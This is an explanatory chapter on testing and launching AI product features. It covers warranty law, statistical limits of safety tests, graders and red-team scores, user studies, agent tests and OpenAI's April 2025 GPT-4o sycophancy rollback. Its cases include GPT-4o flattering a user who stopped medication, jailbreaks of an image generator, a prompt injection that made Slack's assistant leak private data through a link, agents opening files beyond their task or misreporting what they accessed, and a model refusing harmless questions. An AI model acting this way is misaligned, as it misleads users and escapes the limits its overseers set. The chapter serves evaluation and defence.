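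Even when engineers know a feature's limits, the company can fail to communicate them to customers. Civil liberties campaigners found that Amazon's facial recognition service had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. The campaigners had used the default setting, and Amazon had suggested 80% or 85% in its own promotional material. At least one police customer said it did not know it needed to change the default.

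Raji and colleagues selected cases of failure, so their collection shows how AI products fail but not how often. Part of their argument is also out of date. They treated worries about highly capable AI as extremely premature, but current models can do many things that the products of 2021 could not. Their main point, that a capable model does not guarantee a working feature, still holds, since even the best model would not stop the summariser from showing an outdated dose.

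Most consumer features can't be sorted simply into those that work and those that don't belong on the market. Speech-to-text software that makes twice as many errors for some Black speakers, for example, works well for many people and badly for others. A reviewer therefore has to weigh the benefits against the harms separately for each group.

### Fitness for purpose in law

Raji and colleagues explain that under US law, a sale of goods normally comes with implied warranties, which are promises that bind the seller even if they are never stated. One is that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Another, the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, arises when the seller knows what the buyer wants the goods for and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement. For example, if a customer tells a shop that she needs dictation software for medical notes and buys what the shop recommends,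 the software should be able to handle them. Compensation is limited to roughly the value of the sale.

These rules suit physical products better than a free online assistant, which is arguably a service, not goods. US sellers can also usually disclaim implied warranties in the contract. British consumers have stronger protection when they pay. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content must be of satisfactory quality and fit for any particular purpose the buyer has made known, and the trader cannot remove these rights in its terms.

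In medical device law, fitness depends on the intended use, which regulators work out largely from the company's own claims. In the EU, these include claims in labels, instructions and advertising. The US Food and Drug Administration can also consider the product's design and the circumstances in which the company sells it. If an app counts as a device, the company needs evidence for the use it claims, and regulators demand more evidence as the risk rises. This requirement is close to Goal A3, except that a regulator can enforce it.

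Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can sue the maker even if they never bought or used the product. That could include the child who gets too much medicine because of a wrong summary and never agreed to any terms of use. As of 2022, according to Raji and colleagues, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts doubted whether software was a "product", most of the losses were purely financial, and no amount of testing can guarantee software without bugs. Raji and colleagues argue that a court need not decide how much testing is enough if the product cannot perform its basic function.

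The law has since moved towards covering software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, though this was not a verdict. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It covers products companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

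### Terms that disclaim fitness

Microsoft's Standard requires evidence that a product works, but the terms of use for some of its AI products have not guaranteed that they do. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, now archived, gave no guarantee that the services would "function as intended" and told people not to use them "for advice of any kind". According to GMX's *Microsoft to change Copilot 'for entertainment purposes only' claim*, the terms for Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, described it as "for entertainment purposes only" as of 24 October 2025, advised against relying on it for important advice and disclaimed any warranty.

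Users noticed the wording in spring 2026. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft was heavily promoting Copilot for business, and that other AI companies' warnings to double-check answers did not go as far. Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all use cases. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports that Microsoft also acknowledged the terms needed updating because the wording no longer reflected how people use the product.

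Cautious terms of use are normal, and lawyers write them to limit liability rather than to describe performance. But they don't fully protect a company, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. A product's design can also imply an ability the product lacks. A reviewer should therefore take the intended uses from the advertising, the app store description and the suggestions on the screen, and expect evidence that the feature works for those uses. If an advertisement shows someone using Copilot to prepare a budget, the team needs to test how well it prepares budgets.

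Microsoft's current guidance for individual users is milder. In its Copilot note of 10 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) encourages them to "review all content before making decisions or acting" on an answer. Even this advice can conflict with a feature's purpose, because a person who checks every summary against the original messages saves no time. The summariser's team should find out whether the tool is still useful to people who follow the warning and safe for those who ignore it. If it is useful only to people who ignore the warning, the warning provides little protection.

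### An assistant for almost anything

Goal A3 works best for a product with a few definite uses. Microsoft's note gives 11 examples of what Copilot is for, including research, shopping, study, creative writing, image analysis, sending emails, and chat that provides support "across a wide variety of topics". Microsoft says that people want different things from an assistant, so it defines performance flexibly, as the application doing what users expect.

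Defining fitness for purpose as meeting users' expectations is reasonable for a poem, since two people can disagree about whether it is any good, but it is a poor definition for a question about medicine. A user who expects a confident answer and gets one may be satisfied even if the answer is wrong, and a user who expects very little is easy to please. Expectations also depend on the company's marketing.

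A company can respond by listing the uses it supports, testing the uses most common in practice, or restricting what the product will do.

A list of supported uses fits Goal A3 directly, because each entry can have its own problem, metrics and release criteria. It also gives users and reviewers a claim they can check. But a company can make the entries so broad that no test could show the product failing them. "Helps with study" would have to be narrowed to something like "creates practice questions with correct answers for secondary school chemistry" before anyone could test it. People also use products for things that aren't listed. None of the 11 examples in the Copilot note specifically mentions health, yet health questions dominate the use of Copilot on phones, and nearly one in five health conversations is about somebody's own symptoms, according to usage data that Microsoft describes.

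Testing the most common real uses would catch that omission. Microsoft has analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations, with identifying details removed, to learn what people do with it. A company launching its first assistant has no such records and must rely on surveys, small trials or data from similar products. Even good usage data can mislead the team, because common uses are not necessarily the dangerous ones. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and the company tests the tasks that make up 95% of them. The five million conversations left untested each day could include most of the questions about overdoses. The team therefore also needs to test the rare uses with severe consequences identified in its impact assessment.

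Restricting a product makes it easier to test and brings what it does closer to what the company has tested. Copilot Cowork, for example, refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, and since June 2022 Microsoft has required new customers to apply with a specific use before they can use its facial recognition services. But a restriction on an open-ended chat works only if the software recognises the forbidden request, even when someone words it unusually, so the restriction needs its own tests. Restrictions can also harm the people they turn away. A person who cannot afford a lawyer may be better off with a fairly good explanation of an eviction notice than with a refusal, and someone refused by one assistant may ask a worse one. Companies also have a commercial reason to dislike restrictions, since people value a general assistant largely because they can ask it anything.

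None of these approaches is adequate alone. The most sensible combination starts with real usage and the impact assessment, which show which uses are common and which are dangerous. The company then writes specific entries for those uses and tests each one. It restricts a use if errors would be severe, it has no good evidence that the assistant performs well, and a refusal would not leave people worse off. For everything else, it should tell users plainly that it has not tested the assistant for that task, which is more informative than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

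This takes a lot of work for each serious use. Microsoft did some of it for health when it built Copilot Health as a separate space with its own evaluations. A large company could probably do the same for legal problems, personal finance and conversations with people in crisis, but not for everything people ask about. A general assistant will therefore always have some uses that nobody has shown it is fit for.

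## Testing the feature before release

A release criterion is useful only if a test can show whether the feature meets it. The summariser's team could find out within a few days whether people who read only the summary know which messages need a reply. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10 million summaries reverse an instruction about medicine is much harder. Companies mostly rely on five methods, and each misses different problems.

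| Method | What testers do | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Run the same prepared inputs on every version | Whether a new version does better or worse on those inputs | Inputs nobody thought to include |
| Automated grader | Have an AI model mark the outputs | Approximate failure rates across thousands of outputs | Errors the grader does not recognise |
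| Red teaming | Try to make the feature fail | That a particular failure is possible | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| User study | Watch people do a task with the feature | Whether the feature helps them | Rare errors |
| A/B test | Give some users the new version and compare their behaviour with that of the others | How behaviour changes in real use | Whether the change is good for users |

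### How Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1

Microsoft launched its image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and has described the safety tests in order. The team was mainly concerned about explicit violence, nudity and risks to children. It filtered such material out of the training data to make the model less likely to learn to draw it, then tested the model in five steps.

1. Raw model. Testers switched off all the external filters and gave the model harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's own safety training. It produced a limited number of harmful images.
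2. Filters on. The team added classifiers, programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden, to check both the prompts and the finished images. Another component rewrites each prompt before the generator receives it, which also reduced the risk. Some edge cases still got through.
3. Internal adversarial data. The team ran its own collection of hostile prompts with the filters on and picked out a small group of images for closer review. Most were mild or ambiguous. The team added more detectors to cover them.
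4. Outside benchmark. The team repeated the exercise on a public benchmarking platform. The improved filters blocked more images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous.
5. Child safety. A separate review found that prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children. This led to the more sensitive filter described earlier, which also blocks some harmless pictures.

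Testing the raw model shows how much a team depends on its filters. If the raw model rarely draws anything harmful, a filter failing for an hour does little damage. The outside benchmark checks the team's own prompts, because detectors tuned on one collection of attacks will do well on that collection. Any filter that only checked the prompt for words such as "child" would have missed the trampoline problem.

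Microsoft does not publish how many more risky pictures the stricter filter caught or how many more harmless ones it blocked, so readers cannot judge the trade-off in the last step. Blocking a hundred family pictures to stop one sexualised image of a child is easy to defend, but a filter that refused most pictures of playgrounds would make the product useless to a primary school teacher.

People also reviewed more than 2,000 images generated by MAI-Image-2, which followed in spring 2026. They judged very few potentially harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying and holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and Microsoft rated the model's risk as low.

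### How many clean tests are enough

An image generator that produces no exploitative pictures of children in 2,000 test images could still produce them fairly often. If a feature fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is therefore about 3/n. For 2,000 images, the bound is roughly 1 in 670. At that rate, a generator that made a million images a day would produce about 1,500 such pictures.

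Statisticians have used this "rule of three" since the 1980s, mostly in medicine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests and calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, only shows that the failure rate is below about 0.57%. For the summariser, the rule gives these numbers:

| Error | Highest rate the team would accept | Clean tests needed |
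|---|---|---|
| Omits a direct request | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| Attributes a message to the wrong person | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Any serious error | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Reverses an instruction about medicine | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The app would produce 300,000 summaries in under a minute, but checking them at one minute each would take a person 5,000 hours, or almost three working years. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the team would need roughly 474,000 tests with no more than that one failure.

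A summariser that only just meets the limit, with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, has a 5% chance of producing 300,000 clean results. Even at 1 in a million, ten times better than required, the chance is only 74%. If a team reruns the test until the summariser passes, that pass is therefore very weak evidence that it meets the limit.

The team needs fewer tests if it tests only the kind of summary where an error would be dangerous. Suppose that 1 summary in 1,000 concerns medicine. An overall rate of 1 reversed medical instruction in 10 million summaries then equals 1 in 10,000 among the medical summaries, so the team needs 30,000 tests with no reversed instructions instead of 30 million. This works only if the team knows how common medical messages are and can collect realistic ones, including those that never name a medicine, such as "give her the other half at six".

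The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Teams often write a few templates and produce many variations on each, and a model that handles one variation correctly will usually handle the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The summariser's 300,000 tests would then count as about 88,000 independent tests, enough to show a rate below roughly 1 in 30,000. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but the reduction is a good reason to write more templates and fewer variations.

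Test inputs also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test requests scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real questions. The test requests may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this because there was no public collection of real attacks. Good results on these requests do not show how often a model gives ordinary users bad advice. Kaur works in a security company's research lab, though the calculations are easy to verify.

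Comparing two versions of a feature takes a large sample as well. Kaur calculates that a team needs almost 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 500 prompts each, the old version would fail about five times and the new one two or three times, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

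Since nobody wants to read 300,000 summaries, the team would probably have another AI model mark them. This grader makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 2% of summaries. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

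true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the summariser this is 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. The formula follows from the fact that the flagged summaries are a mixture of real errors and false alarms, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. In 100,000 summaries the mixture would look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
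|---|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 1,013 | 253 | 1,266 |
| Good summaries | 987 | 97,747 | 98,734 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Almost half the flags are false alarms, and the grader misses 253 bad summaries. The team estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people mark a sample of the same outputs, and small errors in those two figures can greatly change the estimate of the true rate. The true rate would be 0.6% if the specificity were really 98.5%, and 1.9% if it were 99.5%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes very unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

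The formula for estimating the true defect rate from the flagged rate cannot correct for a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader that checked a live agent handling customers' transactions over several turns. In one batch, the grader reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula estimates a true rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity. Only people reading a sample of the passed conversations could have revealed the problem.

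The grader's errors also change how many clean results the team needs. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the team needs 375,000 clean results if the grader catches 80% of bad summaries, and 1.5 million if it catches only 20%. With a specificity of 99%, the grader would also wrongly flag about 3,000 of 300,000 summaries, so the team would never get a run with no flags. People would have to read the flagged summaries, which would take about 50 hours at a minute each. This is a sensible way to divide the work, provided they also read some of the summaries that the grader passed.

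People do not always agree on the right mark. If a summary leaves out a joke that one friend made about another, some readers would call it complete and others would not. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens in such cases when a company picks its AI grader by agreement with human marks. The usual method makes each rater choose one answer and treats the most common choice as correct, which hides that a rater may have found both answers reasonable. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated whether text was toxic, the grader this method selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for such disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable.

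### What a red-team score measures

Red teaming can be useful without statistics. If a tester gets the summariser to present a scammer's message as an urgent request from the user's bank, the team knows the attack works and can start fixing the weakness. Problems arise when a company calculates the percentage of attacks that succeed and compares it with another such percentage.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) examines how published studies calculate attack success rates. One study reported that its jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an older method. But it had sampled 392 responses to each request with the new method and one with the old. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2, a 2023 model,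 a set of harmful requests without a jailbreak, repeating each up to 50 times with the randomness turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of them.

The requests used to test a model may themselves be harmless. One set of supposedly forbidden prompts included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A model that answered all ten would have looked extremely unsafe.

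Grader errors can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In one of the paper's examples, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But it raises more false alarms on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This could easily happen when a company tests a feature before and after adding a safeguard, because the safeguard changes the style of the answers. The company should keep the requests and the number of attempts the same, and have people check the grader's judgments on each version separately.

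A failed attack is also hard to interpret. Kaur suggests first trying the same attack on a system known to be unsafe. If skilled testers break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is strong evidence of safety, because it is nine times as likely with an acceptable system. It would be weak evidence if they also broke 85% of acceptable systems. Kaur also warns that when an expert tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, the whole campaign should count as one test.

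### Right once and right every time

Most published scores record how often a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could answer easy questions correctly every time. The Google team wrote 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising.

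The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered all four variants four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also became large on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

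These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team kept a question only if some model had already got it wrong. Most of the 18 models, though, came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team had not used them to select the questions. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The team did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for consistency.

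About half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a test exposes only failures of the second kind. The summariser's team should therefore run each test conversation several times and change its details, such as the names, the order of messages or the time of a dose. Kelly and colleagues found that most problem families with a failure had only one faulty variant, so a team that tested one wording of each problem would often have missed the failure.

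Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. When the team cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. A company whose feature reads photographs of medicine labels should not expect a higher reasoning setting to fix the feature's mistakes.

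### When people use the model

In a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues showed that a model's score when tested alone may reveal little about a feature that uses it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

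| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms. In other cases the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the person did not pick it out from its other suggestions. The researchers also had language models play the patients, a common and cheap substitute for a user study. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, so the simulation did not predict the failure.

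All three models date from spring 2024. The models of late 2026 know more medicine and are better at asking for missing details, so the gap may well be smaller now. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully. Still, a company cannot measure the gap for its own product by giving the model a medical exam.

One possible remedy is for the assistant to ask follow-up questions, as Copilot Health does. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested an assistant designed to seek more context against the model it was built from. The 130 participants asked about their own health and found the new assistant more helpful, efficient and relevant. This is evidence of what people prefer, but finding out whether they make better decisions would still require a trial like that of Bean and colleagues.

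The team could test the summariser with a fairly simple study. One group would read summaries of invented chats and say which messages need a reply, while a second group would do the same after reading the original messages. If 388 of 400 people who read only the summary answered correctly, the team could be reasonably confident that the true share of correct answers was above its criterion of 95%. Comparing the groups would show how much time the summary saves and whether people who read everything answer more accurately.

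The team could also measure how often users act on serious errors, which the earlier estimate of 100 harmful events a day assumed to be 2%. Researchers could plant a reversed instruction in a summary and count how many participants follow it without opening the original. If 10 of 500 did, the estimate would still be 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 3.7%, or roughly 50 to 180 harmful events a day. People who know they are in a study may check more carefully than they would in everyday use, so the real figure could be higher.

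### What an A/B test adds

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the change. The test runs in the real product, so it can reveal behaviour that volunteers in a study would be unlikely to show, such as ignoring the summaries after the first week.

The company can count clicks, replies and time spent, but it has to interpret them. People might spend longer in the app because the summaries lead them to interesting conversations or because they have to hunt for what a summary left out. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in A/B tests, but OpenAI later withdrew it because it flattered users. It helps to decide in advance which result would count against the launch, and to include a measure that users would endorse on reflection, such as how often they miss a message that needed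 an answer.

Rare harm is nearly invisible in A/B tests. Under the earlier assumptions, if a million people try the summariser for a week, they receive 70 million summaries, of which about 700 contain a serious error and 14 lead to harm. The click records would not identify those 14 cases. An A/B test also releases the feature to real people, so it should come after the other tests and exclude anyone for whom the feature may be dangerous.

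Messaging apps are also harder to test because their users affect each other. If summaries help one family member reply faster, the others behave differently too, including those with the old version. The company can reduce this effect by assigning whole groups of people who often write to each other to the same version.

### Long conversations

A chatbot that is safe in a single exchange may become less safe as the conversation goes on, as the AI toys did. Even if the risk at each turn stays constant, a longer conversation is more likely to include a bad answer. If the chance of a bad answer is 1% at each turn, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is about 40%.

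Testers can script long conversations, but a script can't adapt to the chatbot's replies. Many companies have another model play the user, which produces thousands of conversations cheaply. Given the results of the trial by Bean and colleagues, a team should compare some of these with real people's conversations with the chatbot before relying on them. The team also needs to assess each conversation as a whole, because every answer to a distressed user may look acceptable while the user gradually comes to talk only to the chatbot.

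Memory makes the problem harder, since a false statement saved in March can affect an answer in June. Microsoft's red team now studies attacks that get a system to save false information. For ordinary use, the summariser's team would have to test what happens when a user changes doctors, jobs or partners and the tool still has the old details saved.

### Languages, children and other groups

The team needs a separate result for each important group, because an average can hide poor performance for one of them. Showing that the serious error rate is below 1 in 100,000 in each of 20 languages would take a total of 6 million tests with no serious errors. A more realistic plan is to test every language for common errors and reserve the largest samples for dangerous topics. The team also needs to check the grader in each language, because a model that misreads Tamil summaries may also miss mistakes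 in them.

Translating an English test set is quick but misses how people write in other languages. For example, a polite refusal in one culture can look like agreement in another. Microsoft is working with MLCommons, an engineering consortium, on safety tests written for six locales in Asia. Microsoft also helped launch a leaderboard for speech recognition that initially covers 39 African languages.

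Language models can give different advice on the same facts depending on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 41 models using 19 mental health cases, presented from the point of view of a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Across 35,055 answers, many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave lay users simpler, more hedged advice. If clinicians write a company's test questions in their own words, the company may test advice that its customers never receive.

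Children are the hardest group to test with. A company should not show a ten-year-old sexual or frightening material to find out whether a filter works, so adults usually pretend to be children. They can find many faults, as PIRG's testers did with the toys. But adults may not guess what a child would type, or realise that a child could take a joke about running away from home as a suggestion. With parents' consent, researchers can watch children use a version that has passed the tests done by adults.

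If a company has not tested a feature with a group, it can leave that group out of the launch. Microsoft opened Copilot Health only to adults in the United States, the same group it had studied in its user research. This is a good rule for a sensitive feature, although it protects children only if the age check works.

### Agents that act

When an agent can send an email or delete a file, testers have to check what it did as well as what it told the user. An agent that reports "I've only read the contract you asked about" may have opened the whole folder. Small error rates also add up over the many steps agents take. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only 82% of the time.

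*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) describes a test of whether an agent stays within its authority. Testers ask the agent to summarise a contract in one folder and place invented records in neighbouring folders that the user is allowed to open but did not mention. They then add ambiguous instructions and misleading file names. The agent passes if it asks before looking elsewhere and its activity log shows that it opened nothing else. In a related test, they hide a made-up secret in a private document and an instruction in a public one, then check whether the secret appears in an answer, a link or a message to another program.

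Microsoft tested whether Copilot Cowork resisted jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside content, whether it produced harmful material, and whether it kept to its task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no scores and does not say what it compared Cowork with. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already allowed the action. This safeguard needs its own user study because people who see an approval box 30 times a day may stop reading it.

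In June 2026 Microsoft also released ASSERT, a free tool that turns written rules for an agent into test cases, runs them and scores the results. A rule such as "never accept a meeting that clashes with a school pickup" becomes a set of calendars with such clashes. The tool makes it much easier to repeat tests after each change, but it can test only written rules.

Most published measures are a poor fit for such systems. Few of the 791 that Rismani and colleagues reviewed account for interactions between parts of a system, and many lack guidance on what result should lead a company to change the design. A team building an agent will usually have to write its own tests and set its own limits.

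### Features that passed and then failed

Kota cites surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat in which roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test AI before release had shipped an agent or feature in the previous 12 months that passed internal tests and later failed. The figure was 42% in the October 2026 survey, and about half of those failures reached customers.

The surveys are weak evidence about how good testing is. Kota does not say how many people responded or how VentureBeat found them, and readers of a technology publication who choose to answer may not represent other companies. The respondents work for businesses with many internal tools, so the results may not apply to consumer features. Respondents also decide what counts as a failure, and a company that monitors its products closely will report more failures than one that does not.

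The percentages also count companies, not features. If a company released 20 features in a year and each had a 3% chance of failing after passing its tests, the chance of at least one failure would be 46%, which is about the figure in the surveys. Such a figure could result from testing that catches nearly every problem or very few, depending on how many features each company released.

In the October survey, 24% of respondents let agents change live systems without human review, and these respondents reported far more failures that testing had missed. The lack of review may have let more faults through, but these companies may also release more often or take more risks in general.

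Kota advises writing down, for each test, which changes require the team to run it again, such as a new model, a new source of documents or a new access rule. Slack's AI assistant needed a test of this kind after security researchers showed that text in a public channel could lead it to put a user's private information into a link. Slack fixed the problem and said it had no evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access to customer data. Later changes to the surrounding software could make the attack work again, so it belongs in the fixed test set, with an invented secret in place of the real data.

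## Deciding to launch, limit or hold back a feature

Testing rarely ends in a clear pass or fail. The summariser's team might find that the tool meets most of its release criteria and narrowly misses one, and that they have too few test results to judge another. Someone then has to decide whether to release it to 50 million people.

### Who makes the decision

The decision should belong to a named person who has read the evidence, has the power to refuse, and does not lead the team that built the feature. Published accounts seldom identify such a person. Microsoft reports that assessment teams reviewed the test results and safeguards for its image generators at every release checkpoint, but it does not say who could have stopped the release.

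A signature proves little unless the signatory has read the document closely, and apparently nobody in charge read Snap's early assessments of My AI that way. A useful record includes the version of the feature the team tested, its results on each criterion, how much residual risk the signatory accepts, and the conditions of approval. It also includes any objections, with an answer to each. If the version isn't recorded, a team could treat approval of "the summariser" as approval of next month's model.

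### When a feature misses a release criterion

Under Microsoft's 2022 Standard, a missed criterion does not automatically block a launch. The team has to consult its reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap.

Launching with a plan to fix a shortfall later is reasonable for some criteria. Suppose the criterion is that 95% of people who read only the summary can tell which messages need a reply, and the result is 94%. The team could launch with a count of unanswered questions beside each summary and improve the model over the next two months. But if the summariser reverses medical instructions more often than the limit allows, a plan to fix it later would not protect a child who is given a second dose before the fix.

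A company should decide before testing which criteria block a launch. If a feature can launch without meeting a criterion, the plan needs a temporary safeguard, a person responsible, a deadline, and a consequence for missing the deadline. Otherwise the team has little reason to meet that criterion after launch.

Sometimes a feature misses its limit only because the test was too small. If testers find four omitted requests in 600 summaries, the measured rate is 1 in 150, which is worse than the limit of 1 in 200. But a summariser that exactly met the limit would do at least this badly about 35% of the time. The team can run more tests, provided it adds the new results to the old ones rather than replacing them. More testing is worthwhile because, at 500 million summaries a day, the difference between the two rates is about 830,000 omitted requests.

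### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone | The evidence covers the main uses and groups, and users can easily undo mistakes | A fault nobody found reaches everyone at once |
| Restrict | The problem affects a task, group or language that the software can recognise | People find their way around the restriction |
| Release in stages | The main uncertainty is what happens in real use | Nobody looks for the harm that an early stage could reveal |
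| Delay | The team can name the fix or the test it is waiting for | Users go without the benefit and nothing improves |
| Cancel | The task is impossible, or the harm is severe and no safeguard works | People keep using something worse |

A company can both restrict a feature and release it in stages. Microsoft restricted what Copilot Cowork does and released it through its early-access programme in late March 2026, then made it generally available in June. The summariser's team could launch in English only, show medical messages word for word, and start with a few thousand volunteers.

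Holding a feature back can hurt people too. Someone who comes home to 400 unread messages may miss the one from the hospital that a good summary would have shown them. This is a reason to restrict a feature rather than delay it when the problem affects only a small part of what it does.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the doubts of some of its own testers. It was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes four kinds of checks that the company used at the time:

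- Fixed test sets measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for how it behaved. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety tests could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
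- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred side by side, and how they used the product.

The update combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, the chatbot's memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of helping them.

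The fixed tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test was a poor check for overly agreeable answers, because it used the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal. If people preferred agreeable answers, that preference could raise the model's score in both training and the test.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but it had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy and had no pre-launch test specifically for it. The company considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well.

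The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users soon reported alarming replies, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of them. One person told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

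OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", which is obvious in hindsight. But testers probably have vague misgivings about many launches that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. A better response to a vague doubt is a short, specific test. Staff could have asked the testers what felt off, written 200 conversations in which a user proposes something unwise, and compared the old and new models' answers. This might have taken a few days. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and Georgetown Law points to public test sets for it, so staff had material to build on.

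### Whether outsiders can check OpenAI's promise

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It would rely on indirect measurements or testers' judgement if necessary. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

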